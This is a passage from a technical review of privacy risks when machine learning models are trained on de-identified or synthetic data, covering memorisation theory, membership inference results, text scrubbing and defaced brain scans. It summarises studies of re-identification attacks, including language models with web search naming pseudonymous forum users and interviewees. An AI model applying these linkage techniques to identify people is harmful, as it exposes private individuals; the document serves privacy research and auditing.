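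Training "only on the release" means that the original records influence the model only through the release. If the hospital trains 20 models on Release B, scores them on the original records and publishes the best, the choice of model also depends on those records. One choice among 20 can convey at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, but a long search with repeated feedback can convey much more. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) examines another such route, data-free knowledge distillation, in which a "student" model learns from artificial images and from the predictions of a "teacher" model trained on the private images. The inequality covers the student only if R includes everything the student received from the teacher.

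The inequality also doesn't account for who can use the information. A hospital might give its release to one licensed research group, which then puts a model trained on it on a public website. The model reveals no more than the release does, but far more people can use it, including patients' neighbours whom the licence would have excluded.

### Actual leakage and measured risk

The limit in the inequality is the release's actual leakage, but a data holder usually has only a risk score. For example, CTGAN's releases of the Adult data usually passed the distance tests while revealing the Dutch person's presence. If a developer trained a model on such a release and gave each country its own input column, "Holland-Netherlands" would be one of the model's inputs. Anyone who could see the list of inputs could infer that the person was in the data.

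Scassola and colleagues' results for the Adult dataset show how much a distance score can differ from the leakage an attack finds. The distance score comes from their version of the DCR test, and the attack scores are AUCs for membership inference. In each column below, 50% means no detected leakage.

| Generator | Distance score | Attack on a typical record | Attack on the most unusual record |
|---|---|---|---|
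| PrivBayes, epsilon 10 | 0.7% | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| CTGAN | 12.5% | 54.2% | 59.2% |
| PrivBayes, epsilon 1,000 | 34.0% | 66.0% | 80.3% |
| SynthPop | 56.6% | 66.9% | 79.0% |
| Bayesian network | 76.4% | 82.0% | 82.8% |

PrivBayes is a differentially private version of the Bayesian network, but an epsilon of 1,000 provides almost no formal protection. A PrivBayes release at this setting would comfortably pass the distance test, although the attack on the most unusual record was about as successful as it was against the ordinary Bayesian network. A model trained on the release could leak some of the same information. The attack scores are not an upper limit on the model's leakage, because a better attack might extract more from the release.

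### Other data about the same people

The post-processing argument fails if the developer also uses other data about the patients. If Z is the other data, the limit becomes

I(X; M) ≤ I(X; R) + I(X; Z | R)

The last term is what Z reveals about the original records beyond what the release reveals, and no test of the release can measure it. For example, suppose the hospital publishes a model trained on each of the two earlier releases with different age bands, and both models report rates. An attacker who knows the class sizes can convert the rates of 25% and 33% back into counts and again work out the 37-year-old's outcome.

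The other data may be the corpus used for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. A developer who fine-tunes such a model on a de-identified file may have no record of which people the corpus mentioned. Fine-tuning can also bring out information that the model learned earlier but had not revealed. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, on encyclopaedia text to which they had added real email addresses, each appearing once. They saved the model after every tenth of the training and tried to extract addresses with 25,000 prompts.

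The model did not reproduce some addresses immediately after training on them, but did so later, after training on other text. The researchers found 177 such cases across all runs. When they removed later text containing names that overlapped with these addresses and repeated the training, the model reproduced only 10 of the 177, which shows that text about one person had helped to expose another person's address.

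The researchers observed this effect within fine-tuning runs and expect it to occur between pre-training and fine-tuning too. They recommend that privacy audits cover all the data in a model's training history. A certificate for the de-identified file covers only the last stage of training.

### Columns outside the quasi-identifiers

A linkage measure does not capture the risk from columns that the data holder did not count as quasi-identifiers. Steier and colleagues point out that no unambiguous mathematical rule determines which columns identify people, because almost any value can do so if it is rare enough or an attacker has the right outside information. Some researchers therefore choose at random which columns the simulated attacker knows.

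Suppose Release B also gives the exact number of nights each patient spent in hospital, and all eight numbers differ. The table is still 4-anonymous for age and district, but a decision tree that keeps splitting until every branch has one outcome may separate patients by their length of stay. A colleague who knows that the 42-year-old was away for 11 nights could then enter that number and get that patient's outcome.

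Data holders often leave such columns unaltered because they help prediction, so a model trained on the data is likely to use them. In the sepsis study, for example, the k-anonymity claim did not cover an attacker who knew an unusual combination of a patient's diagnoses.

### Feldman's long-tail argument

The data processing inequality limits how much a model can retain about individual records. Theorists have also asked how much it must retain to be accurate. Retaining details of particular training records, beyond the general pattern, is called memorisation. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines it for the label, or outcome, of one record i in a dataset S:

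mem(i) = Pr[model trained on S predicts yᵢ] − Pr[model trained on S without i predicts yᵢ]

Here yᵢ is the recorded outcome. For example, a model might predict that each patient will have the same outcome as the training patient closest in age. It correctly predicts no readmission for the 55-year-old when that patient's record is in the training data. If the record is removed, the closest patients are 48 and 62, both readmitted, so the prediction is wrong and the memorisation score is 1. The score for the 26-year-old is 0, because the 22-year-old had the same outcome.

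Memorisation sounds like a fault, since a good model is supposed to learn patterns. Feldman argues that it can be necessary when the data consist of many small subpopulations:

1. Many subpopulations are rare, so some appear only once in a dataset of n records.
2. The learner cannot predict the outcome for such a subpopulation from the rest of the data, so it has to memorise the single example.
3. Some of these subpopulations make up about 1/n of the population. Memorising their examples helps, because similar people will appear again.
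4. Others are so rare that memorising their examples is practically useless.
5. A single example does not reveal which kind it is. A learner that wants the benefit in step 3 must therefore memorise the useless examples too.

Some training records are the only ones from their subpopulation. Feldman proves that a learner's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least τ₁ times the expected number of these records that its model gets wrong, where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once in the data. One numerical example has n = 50,000 records and 50,000 subpopulations, and the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the records are the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A learner that does not fit these records has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum.

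The result assumes that the learner cannot infer the outcomes of rare groups from common ones, that fitting one member of a group helps with the others, and that subpopulations with frequencies of about 1/n make up a substantial part of the data. If there are almost no such subpopulations, τ₁ is negligible and so is the benefit of memorising. Where the assumptions hold, limiting memorisation reduces accuracy most in the least common groups.

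A model can memorise training records in this sense even if it does not perform much worse on new data, the usual sign of overfitting. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) note in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* that even models that generalise well can leak information about a small subset of their training records.

### Memorising irrelevant details

Feldman's theorem concerns outcomes, but *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) shows that a model may also have to retain details irrelevant to its task. In one of the paper's problems, each record has d yes/no features, and the model has to predict which subpopulation the record came from. Every subpopulation has fixed values for a small share ρ of the features, chosen at random. The other features are set by coin flips and so are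 irrelevant to the task. However, a learner with only one example from a subpopulation cannot determine which features are fixed.

The proof runs roughly as follows, for m subpopulations with one training record each:

1. To name the right subpopulation for a new record, the model and the new record must together provide about log₂ m bits of information.
2. The new record is like a noisy copy of one training record. The two agree on the fixed features and on about half of the others.
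3. The noise destroys information. If the model holds a certain number of bits about a training record, it holds at most ρ² times as many about the noisy copy.
4. The new record could match any of the m training records, so the information available for naming its subpopulation is at most ρ²/m times what the model holds about all of them.
5. Brown and colleagues make the problem just solvable by setting ρ² to about 2 ln m / d. The model must then hold at least m log₂ m / ρ², or about 0.72 × md bits.

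The training records contain md bits, and a model that is almost always right has to retain about 72% of them. Most of this information is irrelevant, because only the fixed features matter. For the related task of predicting the next symbol in a sequence, a model provably has to retain nearly everything about a large subset of the records.

An attacker might be unable to extract the information these theorems measure, so Brown and colleagues also tested attacks. They generated 500 records with 1,000 features each from 500 subpopulations, each of which fixed about 17% of the features. The attacker could query the trained model and knew the label of a record that was the only one from its subpopulation. One attack started from a random record and went through the features one by one, keeping whichever value made the model more confident in that label. It recovered almost every feature from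 a logistic regression, and another attack recovered about 98% from a neural network.

The neural network retained details of its training records before it could use them to make accurate predictions. After about 750 of its 2,000 training steps, it misclassified almost all new members of subpopulations that had only one training record, but an attack could already recover nearly 90% of the features of those records. Poor predictions therefore don't show that a model has retained little of its training data.

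### How widely the lower bounds apply

Brown and colleagues' result assumes that subpopulations are independent, that many of them appear only once in the sample, and that the model's accuracy is close to the best possible for the sample size. They acknowledge that independence is a considerable simplification for language and images, though they expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it. With enough records, hardly any subpopulation appears only once, so the result no longer applies.

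Feldman and colleagues measured this effect of sample size in several simpler problems, where the model must tell whether a record belongs to a particular cluster. With one example of the cluster, an accurate model has to memorise on the order of d bits. With n examples, the requirement falls to about d/n bits in two of the problems, and much faster in a third. Collecting more records from rare groups can therefore improve accuracy and reduce the need for memorisation.

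Other learning problems do not require memorisation. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) studies stochastic convex optimisation, in which every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. For any algorithm that memorises its training data, the paper constructs another that generalises about as well without memorising. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the results on necessary memorisation extend to typical datasets. Those results are best read as proofs that accuracy can require memorisation. They do not establish that every accurate model trained on hospital records has memorised patients.

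When a model is trained on released data, these results apply to the released rows. If k-anonymity covers every predictor, no combination of values occurs only once, so the model cannot memorise a single patient's combination. The model then probably loses the accuracy that Feldman associates with rare groups, which fits the losses for small groups described earlier. But if a hundred other columns keep their original values, the table still contains many unique records, and the model may retain details from those columns that are true of real patients but irrelevant to its task.

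### The privacy onion effect

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found that removing the unusual records that leak most reduced leakage much less than expected. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images, and measured how easily a membership inference attack could identify each one, averaging over 200,000 models. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images, trained new models on the rest and repeated the attack.

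| Images attacked | Share of members identified at a false positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 safest, with the other 5,000 still in training | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000, after retraining without the other 5,000 | 0.6% |

Removing the first layer of exposed images had uncovered a second, and the researchers ruled out several simple explanations. Measurement noise was not the cause, because two independent sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images. The smaller dataset was not the cause either, because removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect on the attack. The effect also remained when the researchers removed duplicate images first.

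The best explanation is that unusual images in the training data make similar but slightly less unusual ones harder to attack. For ten images that had become much more exposed, removing only the 25 most influential training images for each produced more than half of the increase in exposure. In one case, removing ten chosen images raised the attack's accuracy on another image from 66% to 81%.

An audit therefore applies only to the dataset it tested. A person who appears safe today may become exposed when others withdraw their data. Suppression in disclosure control can have the same effect, so a hospital that deletes its riskiest records has to measure the risk to the remaining patients again, using models trained without those records.

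Later work has found similar effects in other settings. *The Impact of Generalization Techniques* (2024) removed three successive layers of outliers from image datasets, after which accuracy fell and other images became vulnerable. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, deleted every email address they could extract from it from the training data, and fine-tuned again. The retrained model revealed new addresses. After four rounds, the same prompts produced no more new addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Models retrained without any deletions revealed fewer distinct addresses, so random variation between training runs does not explain the result.

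Adding records can also expose more of the original ones. When Borkar and colleagues increased the number of addresses in the training data tenfold, they could extract up to about 7.5 times as many of the original addresses.

The onion effect does not occur in every setting. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a defence that filters out exposed records during differentially private training on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Across 1,000 models, even the most exposed remaining record leaked much less than a deliberately vulnerable test record had before filtering. The detected leakage fell to zero with a correction for choosing the most exposed record after the fact. The paper describes the effect as specific to the algorithm. Private training may explain part of the difference, since it already limits the influence of every record.

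### Attacks on models trained on de-identified data

Few experiments have attacked models trained on de-identified tables, as opposed to the tables themselves. *Anonymizing Machine Learning Models* (2020), an early example, reports attacks on random forests and neural networks trained on k-anonymised versions of the Adult data and a loan dataset. The membership attack assumed a strong attacker who already knew some of the training records. The paper concludes that k-anonymisation can defend effectively against membership and attribute inference. But its attack results are averages, which can hide a few exposed people, and it predates the stronger attacks that Carlini and colleagues used.

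In *When Machine Learning Models Leak*, Slokom, de Wolf and Larson (2023) attacked a classifier that predicts whether someone in the Netherlands will move home within two years. They used linked official records on about 150,000 people, with 30 selected attributes plus gender and income. They trained one classifier on the original data and another on synthetic data from SynthPop, which uses decision trees to generate one column at a time.

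The attacker wants to learn a person's gender, age or income, and already knows the person's other attributes and whether the person moved. The attacker tries each possible value of the missing attribute in the model. If only one value leads to the correct prediction, the attacker chooses it. Otherwise the attacker guesses the most common value in the published totals. The attack counts as successful if it does better than always guessing that value.

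The attack succeeded against the original classifier, and the classifier trained on synthetic data was only slightly less vulnerable. But the attack also worked on people who were not in the training data. By Dwork's standard, that part of its success comes from patterns in the population and discloses nothing from an individual's record. Synthetic data that preserve those patterns will also preserve that part of the attack's success, which may be why the improvement was so small.

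In the most detailed recent experiment, Zhao and Zhang trained image classifiers on substitutes for CIFAR-10 and attacked only the final models. Their targets were 500 images with deliberately wrong labels, which stand in for the most exposed people because a model can fit such labels only by memorising them. For each method they trained 32 models, and each target was in the private data for half of them. They measured the share of members that the attack identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

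Dataset distillation methods optimise a small set of artificial images so that a model trained on them behaves like one trained on the full data. The optimisation can start from private images, unrelated images or random noise.

| Distillation method | Starting images | Model accuracy | Members identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | Private | 84.3% | 18.0% |
| Distribution matching | Unrelated | 75.0% | 0.18% |
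| Distribution matching | Noise | 72.5% | 0.24% |
| Trajectory matching (MTT) | Private | 81.8% | 1.5% |
| Trajectory matching (MTT) | Unrelated | 80.4% | 0.18% |
| Trajectory matching (DATM) | Private | 84.5% | 1.3% |

Random guessing would identify 0.1%. Distribution matching leaked heavily when it started from private images, even though the classifier never trained on an original image. MTT came close to the guessing rate when it started from unrelated images, and was only slightly less accurate than when it started from private ones. All of these models were much less accurate than a model trained in the ordinary way on the full data, which reached 94.8%.

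Selecting a subset of real images also gave poor protection. A method that chose 20,000 informative images kept 74% of the mislabelled ones, whereas random selection kept about 40%. The informative subset produced a more accurate model than the random one but leaked considerably more. This is consistent with Feldman's argument, since selecting informative examples tends to favour unusual ones.

### When the model leaks less than the release

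Zhao and Zhang also found that a model can leak little even when its training data are plainly unsafe. With some distillation methods, the attack on the model rarely succeeded, although the artificial images looked almost exactly like the private ones. They do not regard this as meaningful privacy protection, and they are right if anyone outside the organisation receives the images. If the organisation destroys the images or keeps them secure, the model's low leakage is an advantage, but the certificate must then be limited to the model and list the secrecy of the images as an assumption.

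*Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis* (2026) considers such a scenario for images of protests, in which the attacker can get the final model but not the synthetic images, the generator or the data used to train it. In the weaker attack, the attacker can only send the model inputs and see how confident its predictions are. In the stronger one, the attacker knows the model's full internal details and has a small part of the original private data. Passing only the weaker test would provide little evidence that a model anyone can download protects the private data.

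*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026) argues that even a successful membership attack on a model is a genuine threat only if it is highly precise, affordable and effective against accurate models that are not overfitted. For the attacker to infer a further attribute with certainty, the training data would also have to cover the whole population, in which case everyone would already know who is in the data.

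This is a good reason not to treat every attack score above 50% as a serious breach. But certainty is a demanding requirement, because a confident guess can also harm someone. The review accepts that revealing someone's membership in a sensitive dataset can violate their privacy, even if nothing else is revealed.

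## Free text and medical images

A hospital that wants to train a language model or an image model has to release letters or scans, and most of the measures described so far are not defined for these. With a table, the holder can list the attributes an intruder might know and count the records that share the same values. A letter has no fixed set of attributes to list, and any phrase in it may identify someone. Suppose the discharge letter of the 42-year-old from district N mentions a fall from the roof of the town theatre. Many people in the district may know who fell, but no standard list of quasi-identifiers includes such a detail.

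If the hospital treats every phrase as a quasi-identifier, no two letters agree on all of them. Each letter is then its own equivalence class, so k is 1 for the whole collection, and the hospital can raise it only by rewriting letters until they are identical. A program that compares values would also treat "fell from the theatre roof" and "had an accident on top of the playhouse" as different, although they state the same fact. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, give this as a reason why attempts to adapt k-anonymity to text have been costly and impractical. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that nobody can specify what to redact from free text, because whether a phrase is private depends on its context. If so, redaction can reduce risk by an unknown amount, but it cannot support a claim to preserve privacy.

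Scans do have a fixed grid of values, but no two heads produce the same values, and the identifying feature is a pattern across thousands of them. Data holders therefore use other measures for text and images:

| Measure | What it reports | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Detector recall | Share of identifiers that the software finds | Risk |
| Detector precision | Share of flagged words that really are identifiers | Utility |
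| Re-identification test | Share of people whom a simulated attacker names or links to a record | Risk |
| Semantic similarity | How much of the original meaning remains | Both |
| Perplexity | How well a language model predicts text | Utility |
| Task score | How well a model does a job, such as listing medications | Utility |

Semantic similarity serves both purposes because the meaning that helps a recipient can also help an attacker.

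### Recall and the identifiers that remain

Suppose 50,000 letters contain 20 identifiers each, one million in total. A detector with 99% recall leaves 10,000 of them in the release. If it misses identifiers at random, the share of letters with at least one left is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, which is about 9,100 letters. If it instead misses particular kinds of name, fewer letters are affected, but some patients' names remain almost everywhere they appear.

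How a hospital replaces names affects how much a missed name matters. If it replaces each detected name with the word PERSON, any name still in the text is obviously real. If it uses surrogates, which are realistic invented names, a reader cannot easily tell a missed name from an invented one.

A detector that flagged every word would have perfect recall but remove all the text, so recall needs a second measure alongside it. Some studies report precision, and others report specificity, the share of ordinary words that the detector does not flag. *Morpheus* (2026), an evaluation of a de-identifier for Greek clinical text, explicitly checks what the software preserves, using a list of clinical terms that must be kept. The software kept 546 of 554 clinical abbreviations.

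Recall also depends on what the annotators marked as an identifier. They would probably not mark the theatre roof, so a detector could reach 100% recall and still leave it in the text.

### Fifteen detectors on the same documents

Studies usually measure detection, utility and re-identification on different data, which makes the trade-offs hard to compare. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, measured all three on the same documents. They tested 15 detectors, from rule-based software to large language models, on German discharge letters and three non-medical collections. For releases that prioritize privacy, they recommend replacing all text that at least one of 13 detectors flags. The table shows the results of this rule for people's names.

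| Documents | Recall | Specificity | Risk that a person is still named in a given document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 discharge letters | 99.98% | 86.9% | 0.05% |
| 1,268 court judgments | 99.58% | 85.0% | 0.83% |
| 5,994 news and other texts | 93.5% | 93.2% | 5.4% |
| 58,636 e-mails | 99.06% | 62.4% | 1.6% |

How serious the misses look depends on what is counted. In the court judgments, the detectors missed 0.4% of the words in people's names, but 47 judgments, or 3.7%, still named someone. In the discharge letters, one of 2,800 mentions of a person survived, but 9.5% of the letters still contained at least one identifier of some type that Maier and colleagues had meant to replace. Recall also varied by language. Across all identifier types in the news collection, it was 99% for English, 87% for Chinese and 61% for Arabic.

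To measure leakage, the researchers first tried to match the frequency of each surrogate to the frequency of real names in the population, but this identified nobody. A second attack compared the words around each name to find the same person in other documents. On the unaltered e-mails, it ranked the right person first for 72% of queries. After replacement, it succeeded for 0.9% of queries, or 3.9% if the attacker could train on labelled examples. Guessing would succeed for 0.03%. When the researchers replaced only what at least two detectors flagged, recall for people in the e-mails fell to 83%, and the success rate of the attack without training rose from 0.9% to 5.1%. Missed names therefore seem to affect leakage more than the choice of surrogate does.

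The loss of utility depended on the task. For classifying sections of the letters, surrogates reduced a program's score from 0.749 to 0.677, and placeholders reduced it by 0.038. For medication extraction, surrogates caused no detectable loss when text was replaced only if a majority of the 15 detectors flagged it, and a small but significant loss when one detector was enough. A hospital cannot expect the best utility and leakage results from a single release, because thePHI leakage results came from a more aggressive replacement rule than the majority vote.

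The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Maier (2026) makes in a blog post with the same title, that a large enough ensemble of detectors has made pseudonymising clinical text "very safe". The discharge letters had already been de-identified, and the researchers inserted artificial names for the detectors to find. Dates made up 85% of the identifying words in the letters, but the method left dates in the text and the scores exclude them. The linkage attack identified only 2.7% of people even in the unaltered letters, partly because more than half of the people appear in only one letter, so its near-zero success after replacement is weak evidence of protection. Maier and colleagues conclude that there is "no single anonymisation score".

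### Facts that survive the removal of names

An attacker may already know something private about a patient, as a neighbour might remember the theatre accident. None of the attacks on the discharge letters started from such knowledge, but Xin and colleagues tested one that did. Their records were patient descriptions from US medical licensing exam questions and real conversations with ChatGPT. The attacker knew three facts from each record, chosen at random and reworded, and used a search program to find the sanitised record that matched them best. A language model then judged how much of the original record the match revealed.

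To measure utility, the same language model answered the exam questions using the sanitised descriptions.

| Method, on the exam descriptions | Correct links | Information still inferable | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sanitisation | 92% | 85% | 69% |
| Azure's commercial identifier removal | 79% | 74% | 67% |
| Rewriting and paraphrasing by a language model | 70% | 67% | 67% |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 54% | 47% | 62% |
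| Detecting and generalising personal disclosures | 55% | 45% | 62% |
| Description deleted | – | – | 44% |

Even the unaltered descriptions score only 85%, because the search sometimes finds the wrong record and the scoring is imperfect. With the Azure tool the score is 74%, so the tool removed about an eighth of what the attack could recover. But exam descriptions rarely contain names to remove, and much of the remaining information is clinical content that a recipient needs, so the 74% is not the share of patients whom an attacker could identify.

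The rate of correct links comes closer to measuring identity disclosure. An attacker who knew that a person was in the data could find the right record 79% of the time using three reworded facts. The two strongest methods reduced this to about 55% and kept roughly 70% of the improvement in exam accuracy that the original descriptions provide over no description.

Xin and colleagues also tested a common privacy measure based on word overlap. On a scale where 1 is the most private, the Azure output scored 0.73 on this measure but 0.26 on the one based on meaning. The unaltered descriptions scored 0.71 on the overlap measure, so it barely distinguished sanitised records from originals. Data holders should not use it to claim that text is safe. A good score on the measure based on meaning is also limited evidence of safety, because Xin and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on leakage, and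 a better attack could reveal more.

### Re-identification by language models

An attacker without private knowledge can use a language model to look for public facts that match the text, which investigators could always do by hand, but slowly. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a model with web search the profiles of 338 users of the Hacker News forum, with names, handles and links removed. The model correctly identified 226 of them, and 90% of the identifications it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The correct answers were known because these users had publicly linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers acknowledge that such people are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users.

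They also attacked interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. As far as the researchers could verify, the model correctly named 9 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, or 7% of all 125 scientists in the collection. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on Netflix's well-known release of film ratings. With the least information about each person, the models reconstructed 79% of identities, compared with 56% for an older matching algorithm. In other tests, models linked records to people without being asked to identify anyone.

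In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether further redaction helps. They generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and removed all personal names. The five best attackers identified 47% to 48% of the people. The researchers then selected 143 interviews that at least one of 12 attackers had solved, altered the text in several ways and repeated the attacks.

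| Change to the interviews | Characters changed | Average success of the 12 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking and paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Redacting phrases picked out by a model trained on attacks on other interviews | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After masking, at least one attacker still identified the person in 85.3% of these interviews. Masking removes place names and organisations, but the combination of a job, a project and a period of time is often enough to identify someone. False details protected more people, although some models detected the contradictions and classified them as transcription errors. This method is also unsuitable for many research uses because it makes the text untrue.

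Wen and Li also instructed the models not to identify anyone, and average success fell to 21.6%. This result is relevant to a company that runs a chatbot, but such an instruction gives a data holder little protection, because an attacker who has the released data writes the instructions.

The 85.3% covers only people with a public presence online, and only interviews that an attacker had already solved, so it does not estimate the risk for an ordinary person. Wen and Li also examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's published interviews and found 43 matches they could verify, or 3.4%. The share might be even lower for hospital letters, because most patients' stays leave no trace on the web, although an accident reported in the local newspaper would be an exception.

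The results of a re-identification test also become outdated quickly. On the masked interviews, GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, identified 27% of people when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 79% at its highest reasoning setting. A data holder who had tested these interviews with the older model would have greatly underestimated what an attacker could do 15 months later.

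### Language models trained on scrubbed text

Before training on text, developers often "scrub" it by running a detector and removing the identifiers it finds. To study how well this works, Nils Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on court cases, health-related text and e-mails in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023). Their attacks extracted up to ten times as many identifiers as earlier attacks. They concluded that scrubbing reduces leakage but does not prevent it, because detectors miss some identifiers and removing more text makes the data less useful.

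The post-processing argument from the previous section explains part of this. A model trained only on scrubbed letters cannot reveal a name that the scrubbing removed, but it can memorise any of the 10,000 identifiers that a detector with 99% recall misses.

A language model may be able to fill in a removed name because it has also learned from other text. Lukas and colleagues defined an attack in which a model fills in a masked name from the surrounding sentence, and later results show how this can work with names the model learned elsewhere. Three of the models that Wen and Li tested identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees without any web search. Maier and colleagues gave a language model ten candidate names for one person in a document. When placeholders had replaced the names, the model chose correctly for 34% of the court judgments and 63% of the news texts, compared with 10% for guessing.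 For the discharge letters, which are not public, it did no better than guessing.

Surrogates reduced the model's success on the court judgments to 11%, probably because a false name misled it. An attacker who knows the scheme can undo this protection by changing every surrogate back into a placeholder. A developer who fine-tunes a pre-trained model on scrubbed documents therefore has to consider whether the same cases appear in public sources. If they do, the model may be able to connect private details in the documents to a name it learned earlier.

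Developers often use perplexity to judge how useful text is for training. Perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i), where p_i is the probability that the model gives to the i-th of N words. A lower value means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 20 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

Scrubbing can lower perplexity without improving the model. Suppose names make up 5% of the words in a set of letters, and a model has a perplexity of 1,000 on names and 20 on everything else, which gives an overall perplexity of 24. If a placeholder replaces every name and the model predicts placeholders with a perplexity of 2, the overall figure falls to 18, although the model predicts the medical content exactly as well as before. A fair comparison between a model trained on original letters and one trained on scrubbed letters tests both on the same original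 letters and leaves the words that scrubbing would replace out of the score.

Task scores avoid this problem, but most of the scores above measure how existing models perform on altered text. Maier and colleagues ran fixed programs on the altered letters, and Xin and colleagues gave sanitised descriptions to a model that had not trained on them. As with tables, a developer who wants to train on sanitised text needs the reverse test, in which a model is trained on altered text and tested on original text.

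### Faces in brain scans

A scan of the whole head records the surface of the face, so software can reconstruct the face and compare it with photographs. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Prakaashana and colleagues on 182 people. Free software ranked the right photograph first for up to 59% of them, and commercial software did so for 92% to 98%. The test favoured the attacker because every scan had a matching photograph in a small collection.

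Many researchers therefore deface scans before sharing them, which means removing or replacing the face. Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024), in *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, estimated how often face recognition would still succeed on defaced scans:

| Possible matches | Correct identifications | Multiple of the rate for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 157 | 9.6% | about 15 |
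| 6,500 | 0.8% | about 50 |
| 865,000 | 0.03% | about 260 |

A stranger who searches a whole city would almost always fail. But defacing leaves some information about the face, and an attacker who already has a shortlist, such as the staff of one company, is closer to the case in the first row. Generative models might also restore a face. *Pitfalls of defacing whole-head MRI* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) develops a "refacing" pipeline to examine this risk. Pernet and colleagues advise against blurring because software could reverse it.

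Removing the face can also affect models that analyse the brain. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing privacy and performance*, applied three defacing tools to 600 head scans. QuickShear cuts away everything in front of a plane, PyDeface removes the face with a template, and mri_reface replaces it with an average face. They then measured how well software outlined the brain's fluid-filled ventricles, using the Dice score, 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|), where A is the software's outline and B an expert's. A score of 1 means the outlines match exactly. They also had a vision-language model write reports on emergency scans. Three physicians rated the reports from 1 to 6 without knowing which tool, if any, had altered the scan.

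| Scans | Face still visible | Other anatomy damaged | Dice score (SLANT software) | Report overlap (BLEU-4) | Physicians' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.98 | 0.12 | 4.75 |
| mri_reface | 0% | 0% | 0.95 | 0.11 | 2.35 |
| PyDeface | 5–10% | 3–4% | 0.91 | 0.10 | 2.13 |
| QuickShear | 14–19% | 5–8% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.16 |

Wang and colleagues describe the reports from scans altered by mri_reface as stable in quality, based on their BLEU-4 scores. BLEU-4 counts the short sequences of words that a report shares with the radiologist's version. But the physicians' ratings fell by half with all three tools, which suggests that quality declined. Word overlap is a poor guide to clinical accuracy, because a report of "no bleeding in the left frontal lobe" shares almost every word with a report of "bleeding in the left frontal lobe".

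Wang and colleagues discuss the harm to models trained on defaced data, but their methods section describes defacing only for the 200 emergency scans used in testing, not for the 33,128 used in training. The brain segmentation programs were also existing tools. The results are therefore good evidence that models built for intact heads do worse on defaced ones. Wang and colleagues recommend training on defaced scans, which might recover part of the loss, but their experiment does not show how much it would help.

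A radiotherapy study, *Segmentation stability of human head and neck cancer medical images*, used defaced scans for both training and testing. None of the eight tools tested properly removed faces from CT scans. Three produced usable MRI scans, but models trained on these were worse at outlining the organs that radiotherapy must avoid. This is a hard case for defacing because many of those organs lie close to the face, and some of the tools removed part of them. Defacing can have a much smaller effect on measurements deep in the brain. Wang and colleagues cite a test of another destructive tool, PyFaceWipe, that found little effect on brain volumes.

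Synthetic images are an alternative to altering real ones. Festag (2026), in *Ensuring data protection for eye images*, trained an image generator on 2,000 photographs of eyes from 704 people and built a filter that rejects artificial eyes too similar to a real person's. Festag measured realism by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the distributions of two sets of images and is lower for more realistic ones. The images that passed the filter were less realistic by this measure, with a distance of 82.6 compared with 51.3 for the rejected images. This trade-off between privacy and realism follows partly from the definitions, since the filter removes the images closest to real ones and the distance is lower when images are closer to real ones. The distance does not measure how well a diagnostic model would learn from the images that passed.

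### The neuroimaging consensus

Face recognition is only one way to identify a scan, and researchers share many kinds of brain data that contain no face. In November 2026, Pernet and colleagues, a group of brain imaging and data protection researchers, rated 34 kinds of brain data. They scored each from 1 to 5, separately, on how likely it is to reveal who the person is and how well it distinguishes one person from another. They settled disagreements in small online groups and then sorted the data into three classes.

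| Class | Kinds of data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | 1 | Unaltered structural MRI or CT scans |
| Distinctive | 20 | Defaced scans; maps of an individual's brain connections |
| Low likelihood | 13 | Maps of brain activity during a task |

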